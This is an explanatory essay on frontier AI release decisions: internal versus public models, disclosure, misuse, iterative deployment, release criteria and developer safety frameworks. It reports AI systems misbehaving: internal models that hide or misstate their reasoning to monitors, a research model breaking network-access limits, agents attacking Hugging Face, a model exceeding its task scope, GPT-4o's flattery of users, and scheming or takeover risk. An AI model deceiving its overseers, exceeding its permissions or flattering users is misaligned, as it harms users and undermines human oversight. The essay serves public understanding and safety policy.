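# Whether an AI developer should release a model it has built, and whether to build what it will not release

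## What it means to build, keep, share and release a model

An AI developer that has trained a capable model must decide who can use it. The developer can keep the model for its own staff, share it with chosen partners, sell access to it, publish it for anyone to copy, or stop using it. This choice has become pressing in 2026 because the leading developers hold models more capable than any they sell. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside and around Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some staff want to keep future models internal, and others doubt that the companies should train new ones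 at all. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Mills's sources are anonymous, but there is other evidence that such models exist. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR found three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. OpenAI's latest public model in early December was GPT-6.2, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The newsletter writer thezvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a chart OpenAI published in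 November includes a stronger internal successor.

The internal–public gap is the difference in ability between the best model a developer uses itself and the best model the public can use. A wide gap misleads outsiders about the pace of progress. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at the public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the same pace.

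### From training to open weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns input into output. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a simplified account of how a developer sets them. The developer builds a large computer and uses it to pretrain the model, which learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of data. The developer then draws out the model's latent abilities with other methods, such as fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task.

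OpenAI tracks pretraining by log-perplexity, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score is better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand that the new abilities would appear at these scores. A developer therefore commits to training a model before it knows what the model will be able to do.

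During training, only the developer's researchers and systems handle the model, and the developer can halt the run or delete the weights. The model can still cause harm at this stage if it reaches outside systems. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after an internal research model broke through limits on its network access, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). The company now requires frontier models to be trained in environments isolated from the internet, and it assesses safety at several points in development.

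Testing overlaps with training. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, measure what the model can do and how it behaves. The developer also adds safeguards to limit harm, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and checks on users. None of these steps obliges the developer to release the model. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI abandoned the release of a new model, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

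Internal deployment begins when the developer's staff and systems use the model for real work, with no outside access. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) note that an internal model may have different safeguards and permissions from its counterpart on the market, and they expect developers to apply it to their most valuable work, AI research. Anthropic's staff already use internal models this way. Those with access to its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, so they are better evidence of heavy use than of actual output.

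A developer can stop using a model internally at any time, but what the model produced remains. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's staff rely on Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 for coding and generating data. Such code and data can become part of later systems and models.

Limited access means that the developer selects which outside organisations or people can use the model. A developer can limit access to one product while selling another with the same weights to the general public. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to the personal blog ai.rud.is (2026). Anthropic sells Fable 5 with broader classifiers (filters that block certain requests) and offers Mythos 5 by invitation through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software. The developer can cut off a partner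 that abuses its access, but cannot retrieve outputs the partner has saved. Those outputs can be used for distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its ability. The blog reports that Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack requires roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and a real improvement on evaluations the company considers high-risk.

General release opens the model to the public or to any paying customer, through an app or an API (an interface for sending requests to a model that runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers). The developer keeps the weights, so it can tighten filters, close accounts or retire the model. In a comment to a US government agency on open models, OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public,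 the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without going through OpenAI.

Retiring a model is slower, because customers have built products that depend on it. OpenAI gave six months' notice that its API would stop serving GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Customers' fine-tuned versions stop working the same day.

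Publishing a model's weights, known as an open-weights release, ends this control. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, study its internals, adapt it to a new purpose and often remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. When OpenAI began selling GPT-3 through an API in 2020, one reason it gave was that access to an open model "cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". A developer that starts with an API can still publish the weights later.

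### Access and disclosure

Disclosure is what a developer tells outsiders about a model's existence, abilities, methods and risks, whether or not they can use it. It often comes after access or before it. In March 2026 a data leak revealed a powerful new model that Anthropic was already testing with early customers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. The next month the company published a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview while holding the model back from general release, as Gizmodo noted.

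In mathematics, too, a developer has disclosed a model's results without giving access to the model. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from the previous proven minimum of 41.6%. The company published the argument and a proof that a computer can check, but did not release the model. Mills reports that by November an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version to present a proof of the hypothesis itself.

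Developers also sell models while withholding basic facts about them. Laboratories typically treat their pretraining measurements as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI sold GPT-5.2 for months before disclosing the model's log-perplexity in a November chart.

| | Little disclosure | Extensive disclosure |
|---|---|---|
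| **No outside use** | Used internally and unannounced: Anthropic's Models 3 and 4, until METR described them in November 2026 | Described publicly but not sold: the research version of Claude behind Anthropic's result on the Riemann zeta function |
| **Outside use** | Sold with few details: GPT-5.2, whose pretraining score OpenAI kept private until November 2026 | Published in full: GPT-2, whose complete weights OpenAI released in stages |

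A developer can also disclose more to one audience than to another. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers, but kept the right to redact the public report. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the material was commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster, but he accepted that removing it made METR's work harder to check. OpenAI published its log-perplexity scores despite a similar risk. Pachocki wrote that the scores show competitors where the company stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this.

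### Misuse, misalignment and concentration of power

Arguments about release concern three kinds of harm. One is misuse, which is harm that people do with a model on purpose. In 2019, OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 for phishing, among other things. Misuse by state-backed hackers in later years is a more serious case. Misuse requires access, so how much of it is likely depends on how many people can use the model and what the safeguards stop them from doing. Staff and thieves can misuse a model even if its developer never releases it.

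A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. Reinforcement learning can cause this: if a model earns a higher score by getting round a safety restriction, training rewards it for doing so. According to the people Mills cites, some of the most advanced internal models also conceal their reasoning or give a misleading version of it to the humans who monitor them. Misalignment can cause harm without an outside user, wherever the model runs, including on the developer's own servers. Stix and colleagues are most concerned about scheming, in which a system covertly pursues misaligned goals. A developer that unknowingly used such a system for AI research would be giving it resources and influence over its successors.

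Concentration of power is the harm that follows when a few people or organisations control abilities that nobody else can match or check. Stix and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a developer uses its best model to build a better one, draws further ahead of its competitors, and accumulates economic and political power that governments do not detect in time. This can happen without anyone misusing the model in the ordinary sense, and even if the model does exactly what its developer intends.

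When a developer moves a model from general release to internal deployment, it removes most opportunities for outside misuse. The misalignment risk from its own use remains, and the gap between what the developer can use and what the public can use widens.

### Marginal risk and lead time

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. OpenAI used this measure when it studied whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat, and concluded that the model posed "no significant marginal risk". Marginal risk depends on what else is available at the time, so a release that would add serious risk one year may add little the next.

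Lead time is the time between when a developer first has a capability and when others have an equivalent. OpenAI expected in 2024 that capabilities first held by only a few actors would "eventually proliferate widely" as algorithms and computing power spread. Comparing models on the same measure gives a rough view of these leads. For example, Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test data, which put it near the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to thezvi.

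### The competing views

Advocates of early release would make models public in stages and correct faults as they appear in use. Others would decide each release by criteria set in advance, such as how dangerous a model's abilities are and how strong the safeguards against them are. Supporters of limited access would give powerful models to selected users, such as people who defend computer networks, and would also restrict what they publish about those models. Some go further and think that not releasing a model is better than any form of release. Their sharpest critics think private use by the developer is more dangerous, because it leaves the strongest models with the fewest people and the least outside scrutiny.

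These camps disagree about which of the three harms is most serious and how much a developer can learn from tests before release. They also disagree about how long a lead lasts, whether anyone uses that time well, and whether the developer, a government or an independent body should decide. The question of whether to build a model at all arises for every camp. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, while some of the insiders Mills cites want companies to stop training new models entirely.

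## The case for releasing models early and learning from use

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing a series of increasingly capable models, watching how people use each one, and correcting faults along the way. OpenAI argued for it in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), after nearly two years of offering GPT-3 through an API. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) extended the policy to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines there as AI systems "generally smarter than humans".

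The argument starts from the claim that laboratory tests cannot anticipate what real users will do. A developer therefore has to release a model to learn how it fails, and should do so while models are weak and mistakes do little harm. Frequent releases give people and governments time to adjust, which one large jump would not. The public benefits from the models, the developer earns money for further research, and wide access stops a few organisations from holding all the power. The 2023 plan also warns against relying on theory alone, because most expert predictions in new fields like AI had been wrong so far.

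The case for early release assumes that AI improves continuously, so that today's model is the best guide to the next one. OpenAI made this assumption explicit in early 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*, and concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AGI instead arrived in a single leap, earlier models would teach little about it, and a developer could only rehearse by treating weak systems with more caution than they need. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi called OpenAI's document strong given its assumptions, but disagreed with several of them.

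### Early lessons from misuse

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, it worried most about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion. It designed its rules and detection systems around the risks it expected, such as misleading political content and, with its coding model Codex, malware. OpenAI later stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including generating spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

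Early on, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because human propagandists had written long articles. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on violations of its policies, and the company came to believe that short posts promoting misleading content could be the greater risk. Academic benchmarks were also a poor guide. Some used multiple-choice questions, which reveal little about what a model will write. OpenAI built its own measures and classifiers, and used them to detect violations and improve the training data.

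OpenAI did not publish a breakdown of these cases, so outsiders cannot tell how common each kind of misuse was. The account still supports the first step of the argument, because staff testing GPT-3 probably would not have guessed what spammers wanted from it. But learning from these cases did little harm, since a company can block a spammer and society can absorb some spam in the meantime.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

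OpenAI has explained one later failure in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the fault to the combined effect of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreement.

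The company had checked the update in several ways before launch.

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, and answers on topics such as suicide | Nothing on sycophancy, which no launch test tracked |
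| Expert testers | How the model behaves in conversation | Some felt it was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like the new version |

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the good numbers. It launched, and later called this "the wrong call".

Many users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

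By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came about three days after the rollout began, and the rollback was complete after about five. That is fast for a product of this size, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation.

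Defenders of iterative deployment can point to what OpenAI learned and changed afterwards. It added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even when it could not measure them perfectly. It also recognised that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had seen a year before.

However, OpenAI could have found this fault without releasing the model to 500 million users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, discouraged it. The tests missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

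The case also complicates the idea that use corrects a model. Real users liked the update in the A/B test, which helped persuade OpenAI to launch it, but user ratings had probably helped cause the fault. A developer learns from use only what it chooses to measure, and what users like in the moment can be bad for them.

### Consent and limited access

OpenAI did not ask ChatGPT's users whether they wanted to test the new personality. It did not announce the update either, because it expected the change to be subtle. A month earlier, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, had accused the company of "reckless experimenting on the public". He told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that no other industry would be allowed to do this. That claim is too sweeping, since software companies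 routinely test changes on customers without asking. But a chatbot that advises someone in distress is more like a medical treatment than a new button on a website, and drug makers need consent from the people in their trials.

Releasing a model early can cause serious harm. Fortune (2026) reported that several lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, allege negligence, assisted suicide and wrongful death. A court may reject these allegations. If they are true, some of what the company learned from use came from harm to users and their families.

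After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before launch. This would answer part of the objection, but volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, who may differ from the people most at risk. Signing up volunteers also does not secure the consent of third parties whom a user of the model later harms.

Use by a small group can still reveal a great deal. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored access for a limited group. It presented the episode as further evidence for iterative deployment. The episode is good evidence that tests miss problems that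 arise in real work. It is much weaker evidence that the public has to take part, because OpenAI found these failures without putting the model on sale.

Wider release helps developers find rare faults. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. A trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of containing it, while 100 million conversations would contain about 100 examples. Wider release also brings in people a developer would never select as testers, such as the spammers who used GPT-3. Limited access is therefore good for finding common faults and signs of misalignment, but it reveals much less about misuse or about how habits change once millions of people rely on a model.

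### What the public gains, and what delay costs

People who cannot use a model miss out on its benefits. OpenAI reported in 2022 that GPT-3 had brought "massive productivity improvements" on tasks such as copywriting and summarising, and had made new applications possible, such as drawing together large amounts of written feedback. It added that these gains sometimes displaced jobs and that it did not understand the net effect well. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), singled out the health information that ChatGPT provides and said his family and friends had found it helpful. He expects future models to help develop new therapies.

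Suppose the public gains *b* from each month of access to a model. Delaying its release by *m* months is worthwhile only if the delay reduces expected harm by more than *b* × *m*.

Like marginal risk, *b* is measured against the best model people already have. The gain may be small for everyday questions, but it could be large for a hospital or utility trying to find flaws in its software before attackers do, and such defenders may need access urgently. OpenAI's statements give examples of these benefits but do not estimate *b*, so they cannot be used to determine how long a delay is reasonable. They do show that waiting also harms people, even if nobody can identify them. The inequality favours delay most clearly when the possible harm is permanent, because a postponed benefit usually still arrives.

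Revenue is a more doubtful benefit. In 2020 OpenAI said that selling access would help pay for its "ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts", as it recalled in its comment on open models to a US agency. The 2022 lessons add that safety work can be good business, because customers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions as part of its alignment research. But the money did not always reach safety work. Jan Leike, who co-led the company's team on the long-term risks of superhuman AI, left in 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Half a dozen people familiar with his team told Fortune that OpenAI never gave it the 20% of computing power it had promised, according to Nolan. Leike had written the 2022 lessons with seven others, including Adler and Miles Brundage, who later became a critic too.

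The remaining benefit of early release is political. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman argues that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that the second outcome is much better. OpenAI also calls a future with broadly distributed power safer. Wide access lets more people use AI and shows people outside the company what current models can do, which matters for the later question of how large the gap between internal and public models should be. But the developer still controls the model. In April 2025 OpenAI changed how ChatGPT spoke to hundreds of millions of people without telling them, which it could do because they all depended on a model it hosted. Pachocki fears an extreme concentration of power in a world where a few people with a large computer can do work that once took thousands of experts, and selling subscriptions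 does not give customers control of such a computer.

### Small steps and irreversible errors

The case for gradual release is partly about institutions. OpenAI argued in its 2023 plan that a slow transition would let people experience the good and bad sides of AI, and let governments regulate it, "while the stakes are relatively low". *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, restates the point that technical and political preparation both go better when people have concrete systems to think about.

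Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, questioned whether the steps would be small enough. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time, whereas some of OpenAI's new systems could differ greatly from earlier ones. The GPT-4o update adds to this concern, because OpenAI had expected a subtle change and afterwards concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Even if releases are regular, training can produce a large jump in ability, which the developer can soften for the public only by holding the model back or releasing a weakened version first.

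Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI, made a more basic objection in 2023. Altman had sent him a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and Soares later published his comments. He expected AI to change sharply at some point, however steadily companies released models before then. He argued that experience with weak systems would not remove the need to get the first very powerful one right, because a misaligned one could leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Soares also pointed out that developers can learn from existing models by studying their internal workings. He rejected wide access to early AGI, comparing it to putting a nuclear bomb in every household.

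Altman's draft had said that releasing weaker versions would "avoid" having only one shot to get it right, which was changed to "minimize" in the final text. Soares also asked for more detail on a sentence in which OpenAI promised to change its plans if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. The published version specifies that these are its plans for continuous deployment, but not what evidence would change them. Soares welcomed the plan's promise of caution but doubted that OpenAI would keep it.

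Some readers who replied to Soares disagreed about whether AI companies should have a prominent voice in this debate. One compared them to tobacco and oil companies, whose interests bias what they say. Others answered that the public must hear a company's reasons to judge them, and that industries accused of doing something dangerous are sometimes right, as with nuclear power. OpenAI profits from the policy it recommends, which is a good reason to check its evidence but does not refute its argument.

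The successful record of iterative deployment comes from models whose worst mistakes were survivable. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that ties dangerous abilities to required safeguards, OpenAI wrote that it had until then been confident its models were safe to deploy because, even without safeguards, they were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. The record supports releasing models of that kind early, but provides little evidence about a model that could cause a catastrophe on its first day. For the extreme case, OpenAI has written that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly.

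People still disagree about how much evidence of danger should stop a release. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an outdated belief that AGI would arrive in a leap. Brundage, who had helped plan that release and later led OpenAI's policy research, disagreed. He said that the company had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, exactly as iterative deployment recommends. He worried that the new account would make concerns seem alarmist and that people would have to provide "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acted on them. Brundage's argument is stronger. OpenAI published GPT-2's full weights only after the earlier stages had shown no significant misuse, and the lack of misuse does not mean that the caution was a mistake.

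### OpenAI's position by late 2026

In April 2026 Altman still called iterative deployment "one of the most important things we've figured out". He also applied the idea beyond product releases, saying that society would need defences against AI-assisted pathogens, for example, and that defenders would need to use strong models quickly to secure critical software. He could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give users less power in exchange for more resilience.

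By August the company was slowing development before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) responded to an incident in which its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and to early signs that its coming model Astra might have critical cyber abilities. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It now required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, because the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing as well. OpenAI could therefore no longer rely on the original argument's assumption that models were safe in the laboratory and that risk began at release.

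On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI, earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the "High" level. The company still planned a broad release, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. This fits the 2025 statement, which allowed for releasing a model only to trusted users if its risks became unacceptable.

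Five days later, Pachocki went further and wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared mandatory safety standards. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that by the end of the month OpenAI had also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

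## The case for releasing only what meets set criteria

Before OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model's test scores were good but some testers were uneasy, and the company had no rule for deciding which should count for more. People who favour set criteria want developers to write such rules before they have a finished model to sell. A developer would decide which abilities are dangerous, how it will test for them and what safeguards each one requires, and then release only models that meet these criteria. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended this approach to AI companies under the name "responsible capability scaling". It also recommended that they be ready to pause development or deployment if their safeguards were not in place.

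The main argument for setting release criteria early is that a developer judges badly once it has paid for a model and announced a launch date. Published criteria also let outsiders check the decision and give staff a target. Unlike a general policy of withholding models, they do not deprive the public of a model that turns out to be safe.

### The criteria

Release criteria usually start with dangerous capability, because a model that can do little harm needs few precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A higher threshold covers novel weapons and applies when a model could replace world-leading specialists of whom only a few hundred exist. Testers have to draw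 out a model's full ability, or they will underestimate it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this as a practice that developers' policies share.

A model also has to be aligned well enough for its intended use. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Developers can support this argument with evidence that a model is unable to carry out such sabotage, has no tendency to, or would be stopped by monitoring.

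A developer can learn how strong its safeguards are by having people attack them. Anthropic wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, than all the participants in its public bug bounty programmes combined. Security also matters, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. For models that could help create novel weapons, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to level 4 on the RAND research institute's scale, a level meant to withstand most attacks by leading state hackers.

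The remaining criteria concern the release itself. An open-weights release needs stronger evidence than API access, because it can't be undone. The developer also has to compare the release's marginal risk with its added benefit. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than closed models or ordinary tools did. They cited a RAND study in which people planning a simulated biological attack did no better with a model than with the internet alone. That result was good evidence about the models of the time, but not about later ones.

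### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a model that could help amateurs carry out a biological attack. The developer can sell access now, add safeguards first, or hold the model back for a year. The numbers in this example are invented.

Selling the model would give the public $20 billion of benefit beyond what existing models provide. An attack would cost $2,000 billion, and selling the model without safeguards would raise the chance of one by 2 percentage points. Safeguards would stop 90% of these extra attacks but would also block some legitimate work, reducing the benefit to $18 billion. Thieves might steal the weights whatever the developer decides, and the expected cost of the harm from theft is $1 billion.

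| Invented figures for one year, in $ billion | Release now | Release with safeguards | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added benefit | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Expected cost of attacks by users | 2% × 2,000 = 40 | 0.2% × 2,000 = 4 | 0 |
| Expected cost of theft | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Net value** | **−21** | **+13** | **−1** |

Releasing with safeguards is the best option here, but only because the safeguards stop enough attacks. If *s* is the share of attacks they stop, releasing with safeguards beats holding back when 18 > 40 × (1 − *s*), or when *s* is above 55%. If testers found that attackers could get past the filters half the time, the developer should hold the model back.

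Marginal risk can also change the answer. Suppose a rival has already published a similar model, so that selling this one without safeguards adds only 0.1 percentage points of risk. The expected cost of attacks falls to $2 billion without safeguards and $0.2 billion with them. Releasing without safeguards is now slightly better, because the filters block more value than they save in expected attack costs. The cost of theft is the same in every column, so it doesn't affect these comparisons, but it matters when the developer decides whether to build the model.

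The table assumes one decision for the whole year, although a developer could stop selling access at the first sign of trouble. For an open-weights release, *s* may fall close to zero.

### Greenblatt's estimate for open-weight models

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help amateurs make biological and similar weapons. He estimated that open-weight models with this ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if all such models were closed and had good safeguards. Most years would have far fewer deaths, but a rare pandemic could kill millions.

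Greenblatt thought the models would raise the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1% a year, and he put COVID's death toll at about 30 million. Multiplying the two gives only 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the rest of his estimate has to come from a probability above 0.1%, deadlier pandemics or other attacks. He called the figure quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

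Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the expected cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The invented example's cost is $40 billion before safeguards. His probability of an attack is far lower than the example's, but a COVID-scale pandemic would cost at least 15 times as much as the invented attack. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights could match that expected cost, because they would have to raise GDP by about 0.1% to 1% more than a closed release of the same model would.

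Even so, Greenblatt concluded that the benefits of open release probably outweigh the deaths. Open weights let researchers outside AI companies study and modify models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks both reduce the risk that AI systems take control from humans, which he puts at roughly 30%. He expects AI takeover and other AI-related causes to kill perhaps 20% of people on average, or about 1.6 billion. On those figures, a year of open release would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced later deaths by one part in 16,000.

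Nobody can measure an effect that small, and open weights might increase the later risk instead because, as Greenblatt acknowledged, they also help outside researchers make AI more capable. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Greenblatt agreed that further open releases might make little difference to safety research. He therefore did not campaign for release, which he described as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. But he thought that people mainly worried about AI takeover should not campaign against it either.

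Safeguards matter less for open weights, but they can still help. Greenblatt guessed that removing virology from the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. In the invented example, release requires a cut of slightly more than a factor of two, so a factor of three would be enough. He also thought better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of ability.

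Greenblatt expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up algorithmic progress in AI by about 1.5 times. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. This suggests that the best models may have reached that point, although benchmark scores do not directly measure algorithmic progress.

### What the developers' frameworks require

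Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to deploy or even store a model only if the model's abilities were well below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not add those safeguards immediately, it had to reduce the risk by other means until it could.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy and dropped its unilateral pledge to pause if it could not make a model safe enough (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

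Anthropic now separates the steps it plans to take regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to follow the recommendations only in some situations where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also publishes safety goals and regular Risk Reports. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which is much weaker than a commitment to pause.

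*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company would not keep. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, included the lost pledge in a list of objections to the company's conduct. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded with his own list of costly choices, including the delay of Claude Mythos. These choices show that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for safety, but they do not replace a rule that outsiders could hold it to.

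OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to deploy it. In May 2026, OpenAI still called this framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August the company was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

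Google DeepMind and Meta have similar policies. The table uses Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and Meta's February 2025 framework, both of which predate the companies' 2026 models.

| Developer | Before further training | Before internal deployment | Before general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** (July 2026) | No unconditional pledge to pause | Internal review; Risk Reports cover the danger of sabotage | Filters, access controls and security for models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons |
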